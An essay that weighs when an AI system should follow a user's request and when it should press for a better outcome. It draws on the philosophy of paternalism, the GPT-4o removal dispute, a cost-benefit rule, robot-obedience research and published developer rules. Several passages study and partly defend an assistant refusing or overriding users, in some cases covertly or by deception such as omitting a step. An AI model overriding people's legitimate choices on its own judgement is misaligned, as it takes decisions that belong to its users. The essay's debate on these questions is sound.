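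| Refuses to give the solution | Yes, if the student has a claim to it | Only if they agreed to the rule | Often |
| Omits a step and calls the solution complete | Yes, by deception | No | Yes |

Giving advice isn't paternalistic. Dworkin says that a warning on a cigarette packet doesn't interfere with a smoker's liberty or autonomy, and the same is true when an assistant tells a user that practice is valuable.

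There is more disagreement about whether defaults are paternalistic. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, calls them paternalistic because they steer people towards their own good, whereas Dworkin thinks this stretches the word to mean little more than benevolence. Some critics also object that defaults exploit people's tendency to stick with whatever they get. A developer can at least tell users why it chose a default. Dworkin cites a study of end-of-life care in which a default worked just as well when people knew that someone had chosen it for its effect.

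Whether it is paternalistic to require an attempt first or to refuse outright depends on what the student is entitled to. Someone who pays for a general-purpose assistant has a better claim to the solution than someone using a tutor that a school provides for practice. The student who told the assistant on Sunday to withhold solutions has consented to the refusal. A university that blocks solutions to prevent cheating isn't acting only for the student's good, so its policy wouldn't be paternalistic under Dworkin's conditions, even if students resent it.

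Deception is the worst of the five, even when it works. Dworkin compares paternalistic lies to a doctor prescribing a placebo, which may leave the patient better off but distorts their reasoning. The student with the incomplete solution may be unable to follow it and conclude that they are bad at statistics. They also learn nothing about how to study the next subject.

Silence about a teaching method isn't always deceptive, though. If a student just asks for twenty problems, an assistant can mix the techniques without contradicting anything the student said. Dworkin suggests that a hidden influence limits a person's autonomy if, on discovering it, the person would reject it and it would stop working. A student who learns that the problems were mixed on purpose might be grateful, but probably not if they had asked for problems grouped by technique.

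### Mistakes about means and choices about ends

Philosophers who accept some paternalism usually restrict it to certain kinds of choice. In *Legal Paternalism*, Joel Feinberg argued that the state may protect people from themselves only when their conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary", or for as long as it takes to find out whether it is (quoted in *Mill versus Paternalism*). This position is called *soft paternalism*. *Hard paternalism* also allows protecting competent adults from their fully voluntary choices.

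Whether it is paternalistic to put the user's interest first depends largely on what counts as a voluntary choice. In *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Arneson writes that, on Feinberg's view, the things that can make a choice less than fully voluntary include coercion, a factual mistake that matters to the decision, poor reasoning, and an emotional state in which the person can't think clearly.

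Paternalists also differ over what they would correct. Some would correct only people's means, for example by making someone who values safety over convenience wear a seat belt. Others would also correct people's ends, for example by making a motorcyclist wear a helmet even if they really do care more about the wind in their hair than about safety. Ben-Moshe (2023), in *Internal and External Paternalism*, draws a related distinction between mistakes by the person's own standards and mistakes by somebody else's.

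| User | What has gone wrong | Would soft paternalism allow interference? | What would interference correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual learner who believes diagrams teach them best | A factual mistake | Yes, at least until they hear the evidence | Means |
| Student who asks for a solution on Wednesday despite Sunday's plan | Temptation or tiredness | Perhaps, if they can't think clearly | Means |
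| Retired learner who knowingly prefers lectures | Nothing | No | Ends |
| Person who wants photo-sorting code without a lesson | Nothing | No | Ends |

The visual learner's case becomes harder once the assistant has explained the evidence. Many people in the painters experiments weren't persuaded even by a full explanation. If any false belief makes a choice involuntary, a soft paternalist could overrule such people indefinitely, and soft paternalism would barely differ from hard paternalism.

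Feinberg avoids this by asking whether a choice is voluntary *enough*, and he requires it to be more fully voluntary when the harm is large or hard to undo. An evening with the wrong kind of lesson does little harm, and the student can switch to another kind the next day. By Feinberg's standard, the assistant should respect the choice of a student who has heard the evidence and isn't persuaded.

Whether it is paternalistic to refuse the Wednesday student depends on whether Sunday's plan was a hope or an instruction. Feinberg gives the present self authority over the future self, so interfering now is just as paternalistic even if the student will be grateful next month. But people can use that authority to bind themselves. If the student told the assistant on Sunday to refuse, refusing carries out the student's own decision. If the student only mentioned wanting to practise more, the assistant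 can remind them of that but has no mandate to refuse.

Arneson thinks it is fanatical to rule out hard paternalism altogether. In his view, interfering with a voluntary choice can be right when the good at stake is enormous and the interference is trivial. Few study choices have stakes that high. Asking a user to make one attempt is a trivial interference, but the user also loses very little by skipping it.

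### Mill's case, premise by premise

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) makes the classic argument against interference. Mill held that society may not force adults to do or avoid something for their own good, and he gave several reasons that the research on learning can help test.

Mill argues against interfering in people's choices partly because even the most ordinary person knows far more about their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else can. Someone who interferes has to rely on general assumptions, which may be false, or true in general but wrong for that person.

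The painters experiments weaken Mill's premise for claims about which methods work, since most students misjudged which method had taught them more. They don't weaken it for claims about what the work is worth, because the students still knew how tired they were and how much they cared about painters, which is closer to the kind of knowledge Mill had in mind. His warning about general assumptions also remains sound, since even a fairly accurate detector of harmful preferences can raise many false alarms.

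Mill also values choosing for its own sake. In *On Liberty*'s chapter on individuality, he argues that people develop judgement and self-control by making choices, much as they develop muscles by using them. Someone whom others guide along a good path might stay out of trouble but would not exercise these abilities.

This reasoning supports letting students plan their own studies, but it also counts against an assistant that does their thinking for them. A student who freely chooses to have every problem solved uses judgement once, in making that choice, and not on the problems. The research also suggests that practice at choosing isn't enough to make people good at it, since most students misjudged study methods after years of choosing between them. Mill says that the young should learn the established results of human experience before interpreting it for themselves, and he did not intend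 his argument to cover the pupils in the Turkish high school.

Mill thought the strongest argument against public interference in purely personal matters was that the public would probably interfere "wrongly, and in the wrong place". The history of learning styles supports him. Most educators in the surveys believed in matching teaching to students' learning styles, so a tutor built on their consensus would have given visual learners diagrams for their own good, whether they wanted them or not. Even Kornell and Bjork expected grouping examples to work better than mixing them until they tested it. A developer who runs randomised experiments is less likely to be wrong than one who follows expert opinion, but these experiments still measure averages and are usually short.

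People who interfere may also misuse their power. Mill observes that almost any legitimate freedom could be described as making some offence easier, so the power to prevent harm is easy to extend too far. An assistant that is allowed to withhold solutions for the user's good could later withhold other things on the same grounds.

Mill concludes that the mistakes people make after hearing advice do less harm than letting others force them to do what is supposedly good for them. He offers no measurements, and the claim probably doesn't hold for every mistake and every degree of pressure. But it leaves an assistant plenty of room, because Mill allows people to offer advice and encouragement, and even to press them on someone who doesn't want them. He would let a bystander seize someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge, since nobody wants to fall into the river, but only if there were no time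 for a warning. If the bridge were merely risky, he would allow only the warning. The exception for emergencies doesn't cover a student's choice of study method, because an assistant always has time to warn the student.

### The insult in being overruled

Some philosophers think that overruling a student could be wrong even if the developer had perfect evidence that the student would learn more by trying first. Seana Shiffrin argues that paternalism means substituting your own judgement or agency for someone else's, on a matter that is properly theirs to control, because you think yours is better. On her view, the substitution itself is insulting, so the insult remains even when the outcome is good.

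The essay *Identity Threat*, published by LSE, applies this idea to education. In its example, Tina thinks she can choose where Ursula should study better than Ursula can, and steers the choice. Ursula may agree that Tina knows more about education and still resent the interference, because knowing more doesn't entitle Tina to run Ursula's life. Studies showing that learners misjudge learning methods don't resolve this complaint, since they show only that someone else knows more.

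Shiffrin argues that paternalism doesn't have to restrict anyone's liberty. In one of her examples, someone declines to help a friend build shelves because they think the friend asks for help too often and should become more self-reliant. The friend can still build the shelves or ask someone else. An assistant does much the same thing when it withholds a solution to make a student more independent.

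Whether declining a request is paternalistic depends partly on the reason. Someone who won't help with the shelves because they dislike carpentry hasn't judged the friend. Likewise, a company can sell a tutor that never gives full solutions because that is the product it wants to make, without claiming to know what is best for each user. This defense is weaker for a general-purpose assistant that promises to help with anything and then makes an exception for a student's own good.

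An assistant can also avoid the insult by giving reasons. If it tells the student that trying first usually helps, it treats them as someone who can weigh evidence, and they can reject the advice.

### By whose judgement?

Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler defend milder steering, or "nudges", which leave every option open. They say nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein compares a good nudge to a satnav, which may find a better route than the driver would, while the driver still chooses the destination.

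This standard is clear when people already have a goal. In one of Sunstein's examples, Luke wants to take his heart medicine but forgets, so he is glad to get text messages from his doctor. The standard also works for people who want help with self-control, such as a smoker who finally quits because the pictures on cigarette packets revolt him. The exam student has a firm goal, like Luke, while the Wednesday student is more like the smoker.

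The standard gives no clear answer when the nudge creates the preference. Sunstein imagines Thomas, who can't decide whether to have an operation. If his doctor stresses what he could lose by not having it, he has it and is content. If the doctor stresses what he could lose by having it, he declines and is just as content. Sunstein accepts that someone choosing between these nudges has to judge directly which would be better for Thomas, and so needs some view of what is good for a person.

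The economist Robert Sugden (2017), in a reply also titled *Better off, as judged by themselves*, sees a more basic problem. On his way to the operating theatre, Thomas might read a website with the opposite emphasis and wish he had refused. To say which of his judgements is right, a nudger has to assume that Thomas has a stable preference that his biases conceal. Sugden argues that psychology gives no reason to believe in such preferences.

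Sunstein and Sugden also disagree about how many people want help with self-control. In Sunstein's online survey of about 200 people, 70 per cent said they had some issue with it. Sugden replies that it took very little to answer yes, and that the question began by saying many people believe they have such an issue, which is itself a nudge. He would rather count how many people use tools that restrict them. A British betting firm with 2.7 million online users offered a button that locked a gambler out for a while, and gamblers used it on about 3,000 accounts a week, or about one user in 900, though many of the others may not have needed it. Developers could similarly count how many students set limits on their own assistants.

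Sugden's objection matters less for study methods than for goals. The exam student openly wants to pass and is mistaken about how to do it, so an assistant doesn't need to find a hidden preference. But suppose a student has no firm view on whether to master statistics or just get through it, and would be content with either goal after a month of encouragement toward it. Then the student's later satisfaction can't justify the encouragement. Sugden also denies that the satnav is paternalistic, because the driver chose to use it. If he is right, much of what a tutor does for a willing student isn't paternalistic either.

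### What is different about an assistant

A teacher who insists on exercises affects one class, but a developer can make the same decision for a large share of the world's students. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that more than a billion people use standalone AI systems each month. If a rule about giving solutions affected 100 million of them and was wrong for 5 per cent, it would be the wrong rule for five million people. Fewer people would also try other methods, so there would be fewer chances to discover that the rule was wrong. But a developer with that many users can test a rule far more thoroughly than any teacher.

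An assistant also knows less about each person than a teacher does. A teacher can see that a pupil is exhausted or has stopped trying, but an assistant may have only a few typed lines, so Mill's point about misapplied generalisations applies more strongly.

The developer also has its own interests. Mill thought some restrictions on the alcohol trade were justified because sellers profit when customers overindulge. An assistant's developer may likewise gain when people rely on the assistant for everything, so it has a stake in appealing to user choice. But appeals to the user's good can also be self-serving. A company could limit students' use to cut its own costs and claim that the limit encourages healthy habits.

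Finally, a student who dislikes being asked to attempt a problem first can paste it into another chatbot, so refusing to solve it may not interfere with the student's liberty at all. Dworkin considers a father who doesn't trust one child with money and leaves it to a sibling to use in that child's interest. The child had no legal claim to the inheritance, so it is hard to say what liberty the father has taken away. Similarly, an assistant that withholds a solution leaves the student with every option they had before they asked.

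This defence is good when alternatives are cheap and easy to reach. It is weaker when a pupil's school allows only one assistant, or when the main developers all adopt the same rule. Mill notes that a higher price amounts to a prohibition for people who can't pay it, and a student who can't afford a second subscription is in a similar position. The defence also doesn't answer Shiffrin, because the friend in her example could always find other help with the shelves.

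Insisting that students practice is also less useful when they can easily switch to another assistant. The students most tempted by solutions are probably the most likely to switch, and a more compliant product may not even tell them that practice helps. An assistant that gives the solution with brief advice at least has a chance to advise them again.

### Teachers, doctors and fiduciaries

Teachers routinely make students do things they wouldn't have chosen. Dworkin lists a philosophy department's compulsory logic course among his examples of possible paternalism. Students mostly accept such rules when they sign up, as they do with a tutor. A qualification would also mean little if everyone could skip the hard parts, but that doesn't justify insisting on exercises when someone asks an assistant about statistics out of curiosity.

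Medicine has moved away from a strong presumption that the expert should decide. In 1992 Ezekiel and Linda Emanuel described four models of the doctor-patient relationship. The table applies these models to the exam student who asks for lectures.

| Model | How the doctor treats the patient's values | What an assistant would do |
|---|---|---|
| Paternalistic | Assumes the doctor can tell what is best | Give exercises |
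| Informative | Takes them as settled, and supplies facts | Report the research and give whichever the student picks |
| Interpretive | Helps the patient work out what they are | Ask how much the exam matters, and suggest what fits |
| Deliberative | Discusses which are most worth pursuing | Argue that the student should aim to master statistics |

The Emanuels kept the paternalistic model for emergencies and generally preferred the deliberative one, in which the doctor acts like a teacher or friend. That preference doesn't transfer easily to assistants. A doctor who argues about a patient's values is one of many people the patient hears from, holds a licence and can see the patient's reaction. The interpretive model suits an assistant better, since it lets the assistant correct the student's choice of means without telling them what to want. It also fits the view in *Beneficent Intelligence*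 (London and Heidari, 2023) that an AI system truly assists people only if it helps them advance the plans that matter to them.

Both comparisons put the assistant in the professional's place, but the developer decides how it behaves. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, therefore asks what the developer owes the user. A *fiduciary*, such as a trustee, exercises judgement over interests central to the welfare of someone who can't adequately protect themselves. Lange argues that developers are often in this position because they control how an assistant behaves and what it remembers, and users can't inspect those decisions but come to rely on the assistant over time.

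For Lange, control over someone makes you a fiduciary only if you have also undertaken to act in their interest. Employers, for example, control their staff without being fiduciaries. Developers give such an undertaking by building assistants that present themselves as attentive and concerned for the user. A general-purpose assistant that someone has used for months, with saved instructions and personal context, would normally count as a fiduciary, but one used for a single request for code to sort photographs probably wouldn't.

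Fiduciaries owe duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour. The duty of loyalty creates a problem for developers who train assistants to keep users coming back, because the developer's gain may conflict with the user's interest. Lange holds that a developer can breach these duties without harming any user. This view is useful when harm is hard to trace, as it is with study habits.

The account is more useful for ruling out bad reasons for catering to a preference than for deciding when to stop. A developer who owes the student loyalty may not provide solutions just to keep a subscription, but it doesn't follow that the developer may withhold them, since acting for someone isn't the same as overruling them. Candour clearly counts against the solution with the missing step.

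### Should assistants promote flourishing?

Laukkonen and colleagues, some of whom work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, call on developers to pursue "positive alignment", meaning AI that stays safe and also actively supports human flourishing. They argue that an assistant can follow every safety rule and still flatter or distract people.

One proposal for avoiding paternalism is to let users choose the goal. They could choose a system that simply follows instructions, or authorise one that holds them to their longer-term aims. The proposal contrasts such "consented guidance" with "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else defines those aims.

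Like an opt-in study mode, this arrangement does little for the visual learner, who sees no reason to choose it. A critic can also ask who decides which options users get. Laukkonen and colleagues themselves leave open when an assistant may resist what a user wants, and whether companies, communities or democratic institutions have the standing to define flourishing. To those who would rather stay neutral, they reply that assistants already shape how people think and decide, whatever their makers intend.

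### The protests over GPT-4o

Many users believed that OpenAI had overruled them when it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu without notice on August 7, 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. The company had withdrawn a flattering update to GPT-4o that April. Users protested the removal immediately. Some said they had lost a companion or a source of comfort. Others preferred GPT-4o for fiction or had built working routines around it, and many objected to losing overnight something they were paying for. OpenAI restored the model for subscribers within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, after two weeks' notice and more protests.

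The users had a reasonable case. They were adults describing what a product did in their own lives, which is where Mill's claim about self-knowledge is most convincing. OpenAI had also encouraged the reliance that made the loss painful. On Lange's account, the developer should therefore take more care when changing the system and tell users about important changes.

But attachment is weak evidence that the model was good for them. People in the experiments on agreeable advice also trusted the agreeable model more, but became less willing to repair their quarrels. By late 2025 several families were suing OpenAI over suicides that they blamed partly on conversations with GPT-4o. Neither side could show how the typical devoted user was faring. OpenAI said in January 2026 that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, but that figure understates its appeal, because people on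 the free plan couldn't choose it.

It is also doubtful that the removals were paternalistic. In August OpenAI said it wanted a simpler menu, and in January it said it wanted to concentrate on the models most people used. Companies often discontinue products for such reasons. But Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote in August about users who feel better after talking to ChatGPT even though it leads them away from their long-term well-being, so concern for users may have played some part.

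A less famous change fits Dworkin's conditions better. In September 2025, subscribers who had selected GPT-4o noticed that ChatGPT was passing some of their emotional or sensitive messages to a different model. OpenAI had announced a plan to do this for people in acute distress, but users had to ask ChatGPT to find out which model was answering. OpenAI was overriding an explicit choice, at least partly for the user's own good. A soft paternalist could defend a temporary switch for someone too distressed to choose clearly. That defence doesn't cover a calm user who likes how GPT-4o writes, or justify making the switch hard to notice.

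## When should an assistant do as asked, and when should it press for a better outcome?

An assistant that suspects a mismatch can do as asked, or it can press for something else by advising, adding a condition or refusing. People who disagree about paternalism may still agree on what an assistant has to weigh. A simple rule is to press only if:

pG − (1 − p)L > c

Here p is the chance that the alternative would serve the user's own goal better than what they asked for. G is what the user gains if it does, and L is what they lose if it doesn't. The burden of interfering, c, falls on the user either way and includes time, annoyance and being second-guessed. G, L and c must be in the same unit, such as minutes of the user's time. If the user would give up an hour for the gain, G is 60.

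It matters that p refers to the user's own goal, because an assistant that substituted its own idea of a good life could make p as high as it liked. The retired learner would learn more from exercises than from lectures but wants to enjoy statistics, so p is low.

Rearranging the rule shows that pressing is justified when p is greater than (L + c) / (G + L). If G and L are both 60 and c, the downside of interfering, is 0, the assistant needs to be more than 50 per cent sure. If c is 30, it needs to be more than 75 per cent sure, and if c is 60, even certainty isn't enough.

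Advice burdens the user least, and refusal burdens them most. Advice takes a few seconds to read. A required attempt takes minutes, and a beginner may be unable to make one. A refused user has to look for help elsewhere, may stop trusting the assistant, and on Shiffrin's view suffers an insult even if the refusal works. L rises too, because a user with a good reason for the request can ignore advice but not a refusal. Advice achieves less of G, though, because many people ignore advice that would have helped them.

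### What a question is worth

Suppose half the people who ask for statistics lectures have an exam. Compared with lectures, exercises would benefit them by the equivalent of 120 minutes and set everyone else back by 80, and switching someone to exercises subtracts another 30. Switching everyone would give an average of 60 − 40 − 30 = −10, so it is better to give everyone lectures, the baseline of zero.

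Asking "Is this for an exam?" works better than both. If answering takes the user one minute, the assistant can press only those who say yes, for an average gain of 0.5 × (120 − 30) − 1 = 44 minutes. Asking helps much less when the assistant can already guess the answer. If only 2 per cent of users had an exam, asking everyone would gain an average of 0.8 minutes per user. A question about goals also won't reveal a false belief about methods, as an earlier section explained.

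OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, similarly says that the model should weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. If someone asks for a Valentine's card for their husband, it should ask what they have in mind, because a generic card is little use. If someone asks about colleges in Rochester, it should assume they mean the city in New York and mention that there are others. Where it can, it should start on the task and ask at the same time. The visual learner could get a first diagram and a question about the exam in one reply.

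### When inferring beats obeying

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a machine that has to learn what a person wants from that person's orders. In their model, a person repeatedly orders a robot to take one of several actions. The person knows how much they value each feature of an action, but sometimes orders the wrong one. The robot can see the features but not the values, and it may disobey. The chance that the person orders a given action is proportional to:

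exp(value of the action / β)

A larger β means a more error-prone person. Suppose exercises are worth 3 to a student, lectures are worth 1, and β is 2. The student then orders lectures about 27 per cent of the time, and an obedient robot provides them, so the student loses 2 each time. A robot that has worked out the student's values from earlier orders always gives exercises, and the student gets 0.54 more per order on average than with the obedient robot.

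Milli and colleagues prove that if a robot's model of the person is right and it makes the best use of the orders it has seen, it does at least as well on average as a robot that always obeys. The two do equally well only if the person never makes mistakes. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn what the person values, because each order reveals less.

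A wrong model of the person can reverse the result. Suppose that on weeknights the student also cares about sleep, and lectures leave more time for it. Lectures are now worth 4 and exercises still 3. A robot whose model leaves out sleep keeps giving exercises and scores 3. The student now orders lectures 62 per cent of the time, so an obedient robot averages 3.62.

Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. Robots whose model of a person's preferences left out things the person cared about disobeyed too often, and sometimes did worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose model included irrelevant things obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than robots that always obeyed. A designer who is unsure what people care about should therefore include too many things in the model rather than too few.

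They also tested a safeguard in which the robot obeys the first ten orders and checks how many of them its model can explain when each is considered alone. If the model fails to explain many of them, it is probably missing something, so the robot keeps obeying. An assistant could apply the same idea to a student whose requests seem senseless, and consider that it may have misunderstood the student before concluding that the student is wrong.

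The model is less useful for the visual learner because it treats mistakes as random, and this student makes the same mistake every time. A robot using the model would conclude that the student simply values diagrams, and would keep providing them. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't err at random. They want robots to eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but think that for now robots should "err on the side of obedience".

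### Five cases

The numbers below are invented, in minutes of the user's time, so the verdicts are only as good as the guesses.

| Request | Alternative | p | G | L | pG − (1 − p)L | c | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual learner wants only diagrams | Mixed lessons | 0.8 | 180 | 120 | 120 | 2 to advise, 150 to insist | Advise, then do as asked |
| Student wants a solution the night before an exam | Try first | 0.4 | 60 | 90 | −30 | 5 | Give the solution |
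| Professional wants code | Learn to write it | 0.05 | 300 | 60 | −42 | 5 | Write the code |
| Person wants agreement about a quarrel | Hear the other side | 0.6 | 600 | 120 | 312 | 20 | Press |
| Learner demands an answer after asking for refusals | Keep refusing | 0.7 | 60 | 60 | 24 | 10 | Refuse once |

The visual learner has a month until the exam. Mixed lessons would probably add six marks, and the student would be willing to study for half an hour to gain each one. But diagrams may suit this student better, or the student may give up without them, so L is large too. Advice is clearly worthwhile, because even if only one student in four takes it, it gains the equivalent of about 30 minutes, against a c of two minutes. Overruling the student for a month fails because c is 150 minutes. A c of 60 minutes would reverse that verdict, and nobody has measured c.

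The night before the exam, trying each problem first could leave the student with less sleep or with topics uncovered. The better choice depends on whether the student already knows this kind of problem. Suppose a third of such students do, and p is 0.8 for them and 0.2 for the rest. Trying first is then worth 30 to those who know it and −60 to the rest. The assistant can ask "Have you solved one like this before?" and offer a hint to the students who have and a full solution to the others.

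Pressing the professional makes sense only if p exceeds 18 per cent, and most people who ask for code at work want working code. If this professional had mentioned wanting to learn the language, p might be 70 per cent and the expected gain 192. A warning that the code is untested doesn't have to meet this threshold, because it serves the goal the professional already has.

In the quarrel, the assistant has heard only one side, so it has little basis for telling the user that they were wrong. Pressing here means describing how the other person may see things, which is worth doing whenever p is above about 19 per cent, because losing a friendship is much worse than an awkward minute. Sharma and colleagues found users treating the assistant as an authority on such matters, which makes careless agreement more dangerous. If the user only wants comfort, c is higher, and the assistant can ask whether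 they want sympathy or advice. The rule also leaves out the friend's interest in a fair hearing, which doesn't depend on what the user prefers.

The last learner asked for this refusal last week, so c is only 10. Without that request, c might be 40, and the assistant should then give the answer. The assistant should also be willing to drop the refusal easily. If the learner explains that they have an early shift tomorrow, p might fall to 0.3, which makes the expected gain −24. The assistant can refuse once, ask what has changed, and accept a plausible reason.

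### Age and reversibility

Children know less about what works, so p is often higher. They also have less claim to run their own education, and a parent or school has usually placed them in the course, so c is lower. If the visual learner were 13 and using a school's tutor, c might be 30 instead of 150, and the expected gain of 120 would justify insisting on mixed lessons.

OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its rules in December 2025. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft, and *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* quotes the association's advice to be more protective of younger users. OpenAI lists areas that need extra care, including self-harm, sexualised role-play, dangerous activities and body image. In these areas, G can be a life, so even a small p justifies pressing. Schoolwork isn't on the list, and an assistant would be wrong to treat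 a 16-year-old's preference for diagrams as equally urgent.

G and L depend partly on whether the outcome can be reversed. A student who dislikes mixed lessons can go back to diagrams the next day, so trying them for one evening risks little. G is higher when complying could do lasting damage. Suppose the person in the quarrel wants help with a message that would end the friendship for good, and preventing that loss is worth 3,000 instead of 600. The assistant should then press at any p above about 4.5 per cent. Suggesting that the user sleep on it does little harm and leaves both options open.

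OpenAI applies similar reasoning to actions its models take themselves. A model asked to clear out old promotional emails should offer to archive them, because the user can recover archived emails. But a model must ask before going beyond the tasks the user has agreed to, even if going further seems to be in the user's best interest.

### What developers have written

OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules that bear on all five cases. OpenAI ranks instructions by who gave them. Its own fixed rules come first, then instructions from the business that built the product, then the user's, and last the defaults that context can change without an explicit instruction. In the October 2025 version of these rules, a model may push back politely on a request that seems to go against the user's best interests, but should respect the user's final decision. It should consider the user's long-term goals, but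 not pursue goals that the user's instructions don't imply. OpenAI also tells models to assume that users have a weak preference for things like truth and self-actualisation, but never to let that assumption override an instruction.

Askell and Carlsmith rely more on Claude's judgement than on a ranking. They want Claude to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview, and also to care about their long-term well-being. If a legal activity endangers only the user, Claude should generally lean towards the user's autonomy. They also consider it a failure to lecture people who didn't ask, so an assistant that explained learning research to every hobbyist would also fail by their standard.

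OpenAI and Anthropic both reject flattery, but OpenAI lets users override more of its rules. Its rules on honesty and sycophancy are defaults that a user can change with an explicit instruction, a requirement that OpenAI says keeps any such shift visible. Anthropic's rule against lying is nearly absolute and forbids even white lies, but it applies only to sincere statements. Claude can therefore argue a user's side of a quarrel if asked, but it shouldn't present the argument as its own judgment.

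OpenAI has one rule about reliance that users can't switch off. A model may not engage in a relationship that undermines a user's capacity or desire for relationships with people. If a user asks whether to break up with a partner, the model should help them think it through and leave the decision to them. The rule doesn't cover a student who relies on a model for every solution. Under Anthropic's broader guidance, Claude shouldn't try to increase engagement or reliance of any kind, and should consider whether the user would, on reflection, endorse relying on it.

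The table gives the most natural reading of each set of rules.

| Case | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Visual learner | Correct the belief, then respect the choice | The same, with more weight on the long term |
| Night before the exam | Give the solution | Probably give it, unless the student has asked to build the skill |
| Professional | Write the code | Write the code |
| Quarrel | Don't flatter, unless the user explicitly asks for one side | Don't flatter, but argue one side on request |
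| Last week's rule | Follow the newer request | No clear answer |

The companies differ most on the last case. In one of OpenAI's examples, a business has set up a maths tutor that gives only hints, and a ninth-grade student tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. The model should keep giving hints, because the business's instructions outrank the student's. But if the student had set the hints-only rule, the later request would replace it, because both would have a user's authority. The model could still mention the earlier rule, since OpenAI wants it to consider a user's history and intent.

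Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to scrutinise requests that unlock a behaviour more closely than requests to be careful. This would favour the rule the learner set last week, but the guidance concerns riskier behaviour than solving a statistics problem. Neither company has written a rule for people who want help keeping a resolution, although such a rule would let an assistant press for a better outcome while overriding only the user's own judgement.

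OpenAI updated its rules again in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*, clarifying how models should handle false or unsupported premises like the one in the visual learner's request. The rules are targets, and OpenAI says they usually run up to three months ahead of what its models do. It also says that training can teach a model behaviour that conflicts with the rules.

### Which terms people dispute

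People who think an assistant should nearly always comply can argue that p is hard to estimate from a few lines of text. They can also argue that L is larger than it looks, because facts the assistant doesn't know, such as the early shift, tend to be reasons for the request. The simulations with missing features support this second argument.

Their best argument is that c includes the harm of replacing millions of people's judgement with one company's. OpenAI argues that training models to choose which instructions to obey, based on its own view of what is good for society, would mean judging moral questions on a very broad scale. It accepts that following instructions will sometimes lead to results that people dislike. The argument is strong when users and developers disagree about ends. It is weaker for the visual learner, because the assistant shares the learner's goal of passing the exam.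 The argument also gives no reason to withhold advice.

People who would pursue outcomes mainly dispute G. The harm of complying looks trivial when each request is judged separately. Suppose that trying a problem first has a 0.7 chance of giving a student a benefit worth 5 minutes, and otherwise loses the student 2 minutes. The expected gain is 2.9 minutes, so if an interruption sets the student back 4, an assistant that applies the rule to each request will never press. Over 100 requests, the student misses an expected benefit worth 290 minutes. One conversation about how the student wants to use the assistant might take 10 minutes, and would be worthwhile even if it changed only 5 of those requests.

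They can also object that the rule treats compliance as neutral by scoring it at zero. Laukkonen and colleagues hold that an assistant should do more than avoid harm. Lange adds that a developer has more control over the relationship than a teacher or doctor does, because it designs the system, sets the terms and can change both. If rewarding engagement gives the developer a conflict of interest, Lange says, it has to remove the conflict, neutralise it or stop. On this view, pressing for a better outcome may partly correct for influence the developer has already exerted.

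However, a developer rewarded for engagement has a conflict of interest, which also makes it a poor judge of when to overrule its users. Removing that reward would address the conflict directly, without requiring any user to accept a refusal.

Both sides can support the single conversation with the student, since it is only advice and lets the student set the terms. They disagree about what to do if the student has heard the advice, offers no new reason, and still wants the hundredth solution. Those who would comply think that, for an adult, c is now too high for any exam mark to justify. Those who would press think that G keeps growing with each solution, and that the assistant owes more than a reminder to a student who has relied on it for months.
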